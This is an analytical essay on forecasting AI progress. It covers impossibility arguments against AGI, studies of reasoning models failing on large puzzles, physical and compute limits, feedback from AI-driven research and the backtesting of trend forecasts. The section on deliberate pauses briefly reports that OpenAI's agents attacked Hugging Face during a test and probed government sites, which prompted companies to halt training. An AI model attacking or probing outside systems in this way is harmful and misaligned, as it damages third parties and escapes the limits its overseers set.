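1. Computers run algorithms, and an algorithm carries out a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Complex systems are non-ergodic, so past data don't represent what they will do next.
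4. Nobody can therefore obtain a model good enough to reproduce intelligent behaviour.

In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 130 times the original stake, while a typical player has 0.5% of the stake left.

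Machine learning relies on a similar match between averages. Training lowers a model's average error on a sample, which guarantees good results on new cases only if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing cases from outside that distribution.

But a model may still work without the guarantee. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a short program can calculate that someone who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round will typically gain about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith point out that real complex systems are far less regular than this gamble. Their argument therefore depends on how irregular intellectual work is, which non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish.

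Step 4 also requires more than AGI needs. A program doesn't have to reproduce a brain or predict the course of a society to write software as well as a person. People have no mathematical model of their surroundings either. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. They are materialists, so they accept that a physical system can do this. To prove AGI impossible, they would have to show that no program people could ever train would have the same ability, and the difficulty of modelling the brain doesn't show that.

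Landgrebe and Smith have good answers to two common objections. The first is based on theorems that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. They reply that such a network may exist without training ever finding it, and that the theorems assume a fixed function over a bounded range of inputs. The second is based on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. They call this an unproven conjecture and add that simulating a brain would require the initial state of roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody can measure. These replies show that AGI doesn't follow from general theorems, but not that it is out of reach by other routes.

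One theory of learning doesn't assume ergodicity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes an ideal agent called AIXI. AIXI considers every computable environment as a possible explanation of what it observes, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No other agent does better on average over those environments, including ones that keep changing. AIXI can't run on any real computer, and known ways of approximating it are impractical. The theory shows that a changing world doesn't rule out general learning in principle, but not that anyone can build a good enough approximation.

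Landgrebe and Smith also question the evidence from benchmarks. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Of 138 problems that a strong model had often failed, 59.4% had serious flaws, some of which lowered scores because the tests rejected correct programs. Several models could also reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. When a harder version designed to avoid such leaks was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored more than 70% on the old one. Landgrebe and Smith accept that some of the gap reflects harder tasks and that bad benchmarks don't prove their thesis.

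Landgrebe and Smith make one testable prediction, that models won't cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training data. Recent results count against it. GPT-6 Astra reached 63% on ARC-AGI-3, whose scored puzzles are not public. Genewein and colleagues list AI-written mathematics, including hundreds of manuscripts, many in a form a computer can check. A new proof can't have been in the training data, although its methods may have been. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics is a closed domain, unlike dialogue or practical work, but that would be a narrower claim than their prediction about unseen sequences.

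### Complexity in the training data

Moderate complexity may help learning, although Landgrebe and Smith treat complexity as an obstacle to it. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, researchers trained separate copies of GPT-2, a small language model, on elementary cellular automata, in which each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Of the 256 possible rules, some quickly produce uniform rows, some produce repeating or random-looking patterns, and a few produce intricate structures.

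The researchers then froze the inner layers of each model and trained only its input and output layers on new tasks. They measured how much training each model needed to reach 80% accuracy on two kinds of pattern puzzle, and how often it correctly predicted the next move in chess games between strong players.

Models trained on more complex rules generally did better, and the intricate rules led to the best chess results. But several chaotic rules led to poor results on the harder puzzles and on chess. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* concludes that the best training data are hard to predict but still have structure.

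This peak appears when the complexity of the data varies and the model is held fixed. It doesn't show that larger or more capable models get worse past some point. It also doesn't show whether the best level of complexity would change for a larger model, which might find structure where GPT-2 found only noise. The fall at the chaotic end depends on a few rules, so the evidence for a peak is weaker than the evidence that models learn little from very simple data.

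### The collapse on puzzles

Landgrebe and Smith also cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, as evidence that reasoning models can't handle what is new to them. The study gave such models four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily larger. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

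On small puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat their reasoning versions. On medium ones, the reasoning versions did better. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. In *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, Marcus wrote that the paper had "all but eviscerated" the notion that such models reason reliably.

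A fall to zero accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model has reached a limit on reasoning, because one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. In the table, the model has a 99.5% chance of getting each move right, independently of the others, and writes ten tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
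| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Almost zero |

This model is equally good at every move, but its score collapses between five and ten disks.

Alex Lawsen raised two further objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short reply that lists an AI model as co-author. The first was that models sometimes stopped because the full list of moves was too long. When he asked instead for a program that would print the moves, models could write one for 15 disks. The second was that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles have no solution, but models still received a zero for not solving them.

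The second objection is decisive for those puzzles, but the first, about output length, explains less. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens. By the table's estimate, the list of moves exceeds that limit only from 13 disks, or from 12 if the model also writes out every move while reasoning. Scores had already collapsed with fewer disks. Length also can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a five-disk tower in 31 moves but failed a river crossing that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river crossings might be rare in the training data.

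Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated parts of the study in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models still struggled at about eight disks when they could give the moves in stages, so the output limit did not fully explain their failures. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when a solution existed.

Elliot Meyerson and colleagues later solved the 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They asked a small language model for one move at a time and took a vote among repeated answers. Their instructions included the strategy, so the result shows reliable execution, not the discovery of a method. Single models have also improved. In the addition task of Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 completed more than twice as many steps as the 1,023 moves in a ten-disk tower, though adding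 numbers is a different operation from moving disks.

Any fixed model will fail on a large enough puzzle. The collapse would support a ceiling on AI progress only if the puzzle size at which it happens stopped rising from one model generation to the next, and so far that size has risen.

### Limits that apply to any intelligence

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count. Developers can copy software, run it faster and share what one copy learns with the rest, and these advantages grow with computing power. They expect limits elsewhere and list six kinds, which are physics, real time, the manipulation of matter, ignorance, computational complexity and logic.

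They give no figures for how far away the physical limits are, but rough estimates are easy to make.

| Limit | Value | Present systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy to erase one bit at room temperature (Landauer) | 3×10^−21 joules | About 7×10^−13 joules per 16-bit operation on Nvidia's H100 chip |
| Processing speed per kilogram (Bremermann) | About 10^50 bits per second | About 10^15 operations per second on the same chip |
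| Information in a one-kilogram sphere of 10 cm radius (Bekenstein) | About 3×10^42 bits | About 2×10^13 bits for a model with a trillion parameters |
| Speed of light | 15 cm per cycle at 2 GHz | Chips are several centimetres wide |

Comparing bits with operations is imprecise, but even if one operation erased a thousand bits, Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, would use about 250,000 times the minimum energy. The gaps for speed and storage are factors of around 10^35 and 10^29. Of the four limits, only the speed of light already affects chip designers, who have to keep parts that communicate often close together. Engineering problems will stop progress in chips long before the other three limits do.

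These limits also can't lie below human intelligence, because the brain obeys the same physics. Coveney and Succi say the brain uses about 20 watts, compared with gigawatts for the AI industry. They intend the comparison as a criticism of AI, but it also shows that physics allows far more efficient intelligence than today's hardware provides.

The limits of logic and computation also apply to both people and machines. No general procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, and some true mathematical statements have no proof within a given system of axioms. Other problems have solutions that take too long to find. If a search has to try every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more choices in the same time. Genewein and colleagues note that such results usually describe the worst case, and that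 approximate methods often do well in practice.

Limited information and the time experiments take are likely to constrain progress sooner. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by less than a week, however intelligent the forecaster. Researchers who need to know how a drug affects patients after five years have to wait five years for the answer, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace the trial.

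## Limits on inputs, and feedback from AI research

The physical limits on computing are far away, but AI progress could slow much sooner if companies stop increasing their compute so quickly. It could also speed up if AI systems do more of the research that improves them. Either would change the trend in capability over time, even if every scaling law still held.

### How progress slows while a scaling law holds

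Suppose a model gains 10 points of capability for every tenfold increase in training compute. Capability then rises by 10 × log₁₀(5), or about 7 points, a year if compute grows fivefold annually, and by 10 × log₁₀(2), or about 3 points, if compute only doubles. In the table, annual growth in compute drops from fivefold to twofold after year 3.

| Year | Compute | Capability | Capability if compute kept growing fivefold |
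| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 125 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 250 | 24 | 28 |
| 5 | 500 | 27 | 35 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 30 | 42 |

Progress slows by 57%, although every tenfold increase in compute still adds 10 points. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, all seven data points lie on a straight line. On a chart against time, the line bends after year 3, and a forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to it could infer a ceiling that doesn't exist.

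### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with an interval of four- to sixfold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a rate of 4.1-fold a year for notable models since 2010. Genewein and colleagues split a similar rate into growth in hardware spending, about 2.5-fold a year, and growth in computing power per dollar, about 1.5-fold a year. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

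The supply of compute has mostly grown more slowly than the size of training runs. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a list of its findings up to November 2026.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Computing power of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× |
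| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× |

Growth in chip sales has already slowed a great deal since 2023, when sales grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Leading laboratories can increase their computing power faster than the chip supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If the three companies started at 25% of the world's total and their compute grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would use all of it within three years, and their compute could then grow no faster than the total.

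### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year, given limits on electric power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (delays that add up over the many successive steps of a training run). It concluded that a run of about 2×10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Power would limit training runs first, followed by chip manufacturing. Latency would cap runs only at 3×10^30 to 10^32 operations.

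Training compute is roughly on track to reach the forecast of 2×10^29 operations by the end of 2030. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5×10^26 operations. To meet the forecast, the largest run has to grow about threefold a year from there. The largest data centre has been growing slightly faster than that, and chip sales slightly more slowly. If the largest run grew 2.5-fold a year, it would use about 7×10^28 operations at the end of 2030, just over a third of the forecast.

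This is a weak test because public estimates of training compute since 2024 are uncertain, and a larger run may already have happened. The study also estimated what would be technically feasible, not whether anyone would pay for it.

### Power, chips, money and text

In January 2026, the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the figure at tens of gigawatts. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, and four more years of tripling would multiply it by 81. Companies can make this much power easier to supply by spreading the work over many sites. The easiest work to spread is serving users, which takes about a third of AI's power according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI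 training*.

Local opposition is a further obstacle. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

Chips are already scarce. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in 2025 manufacturers ran short of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors into one unit. AI developers also need the same chips both to train models and to serve paying customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can process for users is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold.

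Spending can't keep growing at its present rate for long. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. If its spending kept quadrupling every year, it would reach $640 billion a year in late 2028 and $2.6 trillion in late 2029. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' combined capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion.

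Epoch AI puts spending in 2027 at over $1 trillion. If spending rose from $700 billion to $1 trillion and each dollar bought 1.5 times as much computing power, the total would buy about 2.1 times as much compute. That is close to the slower rate in the worked example, although some of the money pays for things other than compute.

In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* argued from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But Epoch AI also found that capital spending at five large technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find investors.

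Text is harder to quantify. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2×10^29 operations would use about 800 trillion tokens, roughly 580 times as many as Chinchilla. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that natural text will run out around 2027 to 2029. The effect of a shortage on progress is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study that attributes most algorithmic progress to getting more out of the same data, which would prevent a shortage. They also cite the opposite view, that most of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better data.

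Chips and power are the tightest limits now, but companies can expand both by paying more. Money will therefore probably become the tightest limit between 2028 and 2030 if spending keeps growing as it has. *Slowdown After 2028* gives a similar date, forecasting that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after some point between 2027 and 2029. Fivefold annual growth would then fall to 1.5- to 1.7-fold, about what better hardware would provide without any increase in spending. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic, concluding that growth could feasibly continue until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

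### What a compute slowdown does to time horizons

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated the effect of such a slowdown in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model ties growth in the time horizon to growth in total research compute and depends on three main assumptions.

- Compute for experiments sets the pace of algorithmic progress, and neither human nor AI labour does. This rules out AI accelerating its own development through software alone.
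- Training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute.
- The power law between effective compute and time horizon continues to hold beyond the 2019–2025 data.

Leaving out human researchers doesn't change the model's results much. When Whitfill and colleagues included them, halving the growth rate of compute reduced the growth rate of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

They tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers used nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. A tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8, and one common slope explained 91% of the variation within the families. This rose to 95% after they adjusted for models whose developers didn't divide compute optimally. They don't regard the test as decisive, because the line still flattened slightly at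 the top and the evidence comes from only two families.

For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028.

| Milestone | Delay |
| --- | --- |
| One-week horizon at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month horizon at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon at 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the horizon doubles every 7 months before the slowdown and every 14 months after it, a milestone two doublings past the start of the slowdown arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings past it arrives 42 months late. If the returns to compute also diminish, as the flattening might suggest, the delay for a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

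Time horizons have grown faster since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. If the trends described earlier continue, the 50% horizon will reach one month between January 2027 and February 2028, mostly before the projected slowdown, so the four-year delay may largely disappear. The 80% horizon was about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 and would have to double seven more times to reach one month. At 131 to 196 days per doubling, that would take until late 2028 or late 2029. A compute slowdown would therefore delay AI that succeeds 80% of the time much more than AI that succeeds half the time.

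### Deliberate pauses

Companies can also slow progress by choice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that in September OpenAI stopped training its latest models until it had better safeguards.

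The companies stopped because they doubted their safeguards, so none of this is evidence of a technical ceiling. A pause delays later progress by roughly its own length. If the time horizon normally doubles every 131 days, a two-week pause leaves it 7% lower than it would have been, which is far too small a difference for METR to detect. A six-month pause would leave it at less than half of what it would have been. Growth can resume at the old rate afterward, or faster if the company kept adding chips during the pause.

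By 17 November, Epoch AI had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the September pause apparently didn't delay new models for long. Forecasters should still record such pauses, because a longer one could look like saturation in the data. Regulation that made a pause permanent would cap progress at a level lawmakers chose.

### When progress speeds up further progress

Slower growth in compute assumes that AI doesn't greatly improve the research itself. Toby Ord of Oxford University examines what could happen if it does. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists often use for growth:

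dA/dt = k·A^r

Here A is AI capability, k sets the overall pace, and r describes how strongly capability affects the speed of progress. Doubling A multiplies that speed by 2^r.

- If r = 0, capability doesn't affect the speed, and growth is linear.
- If r is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential.
- If r = 1, growth is exponential.
- If r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date.

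If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, that date is 1/(r − 1) years away, which is one year for r = 2 and ten years for r = 1.1.

In one version of the model, AI does all the research and A measures how efficiently it uses compute. If the amount of compute is fixed, r equals 1 + λ − β. Here λ measures how much extra researchers speed up the work, and is at most 1 because they partly duplicate one another, while β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, which makes r 1.2, and slower than exponential if the two values are swapped, which makes r 0.8.

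The power A^r is only one possible formula. If dA/dt = A·log(A), growth is faster than exponential, but A stays finite at every date. Ord therefore distinguishes super-exponential growth from growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Many earlier models had treated the two as the same.

### Generation time

The equation also assumes that every improvement takes effect at once. In practice, an AI system has to help design a successor, which developers then have to train and deploy before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

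Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and the first takes two years. The next takes one year, then six months, then three, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. Ray Solomonoff described a process like this in 1985. If no generation can take less than three months, research is 32 times as fast by the end of year 4 as at the start, and its speed then doubles every three months. That growth is exponential and never reaches infinity.

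Ord proves that this holds generally. With a fixed minimum generation time, A can't reach infinity at a finite date however much each generation improves it, because only finitely many generations can happen before then. If generation times shrink towards zero fast enough, even a small constant gain per generation is sufficient. He thinks it very unlikely that they can, since training runs and new chip factories take time. He describes a plausible path with four phases:

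1. Human researchers drive exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time stops falling, and growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off, as in a logistic curve.

The ceiling could come from the limits on any intelligence described earlier, such as the need for experiments. It could also lie lower, for several reasons:

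- The energy and materials within reach are finite.
- The best possible silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows.
- Neural networks may be much worse than the best possible algorithms.
- Training data may lack the information needed for some skills.
- The first system may have flaws that stop the process early.

These ceilings could be at very different levels, so an intelligence explosion could end far below the limits of intelligence. Whether progress appears to level off also depends on the measure. METR's time horizon could go to infinity once a system became perfectly reliable on the kinds of task tested, even if it still learned slowly or lacked creativity.

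Ord also concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out runaway growth unless the forecaster assumes a particular formula. The time A takes to reach infinity depends on how fast progress is at every future level of A, including levels nobody has observed. If r were 2 up to A = 100 and 0.5 above it, a forecast based only on data from below 100 would predict an explosion that never happens. Growth can also keep accelerating without reaching infinity. If monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. Ord still counts a measured r above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and suggests that laboratories report their generation times.

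### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and METR researchers, ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more staff, compute or other outside inputs. This is a more modest question than whether growth will reach infinity. Their calculation follows a loop with three links.

1. Research effort improves algorithms. Both have roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient.
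2. Better algorithms raise capability. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a tenfold gain adds about 15 points.
3. More capable AI increases research effort. The size of this effect is the main unknown.

Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% gain in efficiency leads, after one cycle of the feedback loop, to a further gain of more than 1%. For this to happen, each extra index point must raise research effort by about 15%.

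Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain, which is 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would give only about 4% per point.

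Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still more than double the effect of outside improvements. At 9% per point, an initial 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.32% and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. This multiplier is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before.

The conclusion that feedback is too weak depends heavily on the first link. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold. If research effort still triples, the tenfold figure lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7% per point, below their estimate of 9%. But effort may now be growing faster, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

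Laboratories have published other measures of how much AI contributes to research. At Anthropic, code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. These figures show that AI is becoming more useful to researchers, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. OpenAI's figure measures research inputs rather than results. None of these figures directly measures how much sooner each model leads to a better one, which is what matters for the feedback loop.

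The feedback loop could also weaken as AI improves. Suppose training involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further improvements to the cheaper process can save at most another $0.5 million. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary growth spurts because AI is better at some parts of research than others. They also think AI progress may accelerate first in areas where results are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. Broader abilities, which matter more for AGI, might not keep up.

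### Slower compute and faster research together

Better algorithms may also need more compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, capability stops rising when compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become. A compute slowdown could then also weaken the feedback from AI research.

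In the table, as in the earlier example, a tenfold increase adds 10 points, but the increase is now in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). The first row assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

| Scenario | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Points gained per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No slowdown | 5× | 3× | 15× | 11.8 |
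| Compute slows, algorithms don't | 2× | 3× | 6× | 7.8 |
| Algorithms slow in proportion | 2× | 1.6× | 3.2× | 5.1 |
| AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress | 2× | 9× | 18× | 12.6 |

In the last row, feedback slightly more than makes up for the slowdown, and a chart of capability over time would look almost straight. In the third row, which uses Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, progress falls by more than half. Which row is closest to the truth depends largely on the extent to which better AI can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe one inconclusive attempt to estimate how well labour can substitute for experimental compute. They suggest that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice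 as much of each.

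## How past forecasts have fared

Compute limits and feedback from AI research could slow or speed up the trend, and nobody can yet check which effect will be stronger. But forecasters can check how well trend forecasts have done in the past. The standard tool is a backtest, in which a forecaster fits a method to early data only and scores it on later data.

### Running and scoring a backtest

1. Choose a cut-off date and set aside everything after it.
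2. Fix the curve, the scale for measuring errors (hours or log hours, for example) and the target.
3. Fit the curve and write down a forecast, preferably as a set of probabilities.
4. Score the forecast against what happened.
5. Move the cut-off and repeat.

Forecasters can easily cheat at step 2 without meaning to. Someone who chooses a curve in 2026 because it matches the 2025 results, then tests it with a 2024 cut-off, has already used the results that the curve is supposed to predict.

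In early 2025, METR estimated that time horizons doubled every 207 days, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. Extending that trend for a year gives 3.2 hours in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, or about 8 on the original tasks after the rough correction used earlier. On the corrected figure, the exponential forecast was too low by a factor of about 2.4, and a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of 8. This is a single noisy comparison, and the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, corrected the same way, is 3.2 hours, the same as the extrapolated value.

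For yes-or-no questions, forecasters mostly use two scoring rules.

- The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better.
- The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A forecast of 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. Higher is better.

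Under both rules, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes an event has a 70% chance, her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 50% and 0.30 if she says 100%. The rules differ most in how they treat overconfidence. A wrong forecast of 100% gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but a log score of minus infinity.

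Scores are meaningful only in comparison with other forecasts of the same questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. Rescaling the scores doesn't remove this problem. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* describes one rescaled score, the Brier Index, where always guessing 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%.

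Checking whether the outcome fell inside a predicted range is a weaker test. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a study that fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014. Every data point from the next four years fell within the predicted range. That is a good result if the range was narrow, since a wide enough range would contain any outcome. The log score accounts for the range's width, because spreading probability over a wide range leaves less for the value that occurs.

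### Why a close fit is weak evidence

Adding a constant to a curve can't make its best fit to past data worse, since the fitting program can set the extra constant to zero. Flexible curves therefore look good on the data used to fit them.

Suppose that a time horizon has grown by 0, 1.2, 1.9 and 3.1 doublings after 0, 1, 2 and 3 years. A straight line through these numbers misses each by 0.05 to 0.15 doublings. A cubic curve, which has four constants, passes through all four. For year 5, the line predicts about 5 doublings and the cubic predicts 11, which makes the cubic's predicted horizon about 60 times as long.

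In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas for predicting costs on real data. One, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, let costs fall with both time and production. It fitted past costs well but made such large and erratic errors on later ones that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

Backtests have their own weakness because their forecasts overlap. A forecaster who has 20 years of prices and fits each trend to five annual changes can make 105 forecasts by varying the starting year and how far ahead to predict. But they all come from the same 20 annual prices, so one unusual year affects dozens of them.

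AI provides even less data for testing forecasts. METR's series covers about seven years, enough for perhaps three two-year forecasts that don't overlap. The models in it also come from a few companies that use similar methods and have all been buying more chips. Even if the three forecasts were independent and two methods were equally good, one or the other would win all three a quarter of the time, so winning an AI backtest is only modest evidence that a curve forecasts well.

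### What other technologies show

Researchers can get around the shortage of data by pooling many technologies. Nagy and colleagues collected annual costs and production for 62 of them, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They mainly compared two laws.

- Wright's law is a power law in which cost falls as cumulative production rises.
- Moore's law, in its general form, has cost falling exponentially with time.

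Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but only by a small margin. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

An argument Devendra Sahal made in 1979 explains the near-tie. If cost falls as e^(−mt) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to production raised to the power −m/g. An exponential in time and a power law in production then give the same costs. For example, if cost falls 10% a year and production doubles every three years, each doubling of production goes with a 27% fall in cost. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

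AI forecasters face the same difficulty, because they cannot use a backtest to tell a power law in compute from an exponential in time while training compute grows at a steady rate. The choice between the two matters when that rate changes, because their forecasts differ only then.

Forecast errors also differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Nagy and colleagues forecast solar electricity from data up to 2009 and expected to be off by about a factor of two in 2020 and a factor of five in 2030.

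Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how such errors grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If the forecaster estimates the average change from m past changes, the squared error τ years ahead is roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/m

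The first term comes from future shocks, which nobody can predict. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, and it exceeds the first once the forecast covers a longer period than the fitted data. The table gives the typical error implied by this formula, as a multiple of the typical one-year shock.

| Years ahead | Slope estimated from 5 changes | Slope estimated from 16 changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
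| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

Farmer and Lafond checked this on more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, using simulated data to allow for the overlap between forecasts. Errors grew with how far ahead the forecasts were made, much as predicted. But the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula implies, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by a similar one. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so extrapolations for a technology improving as fast as AI may have larger errors.

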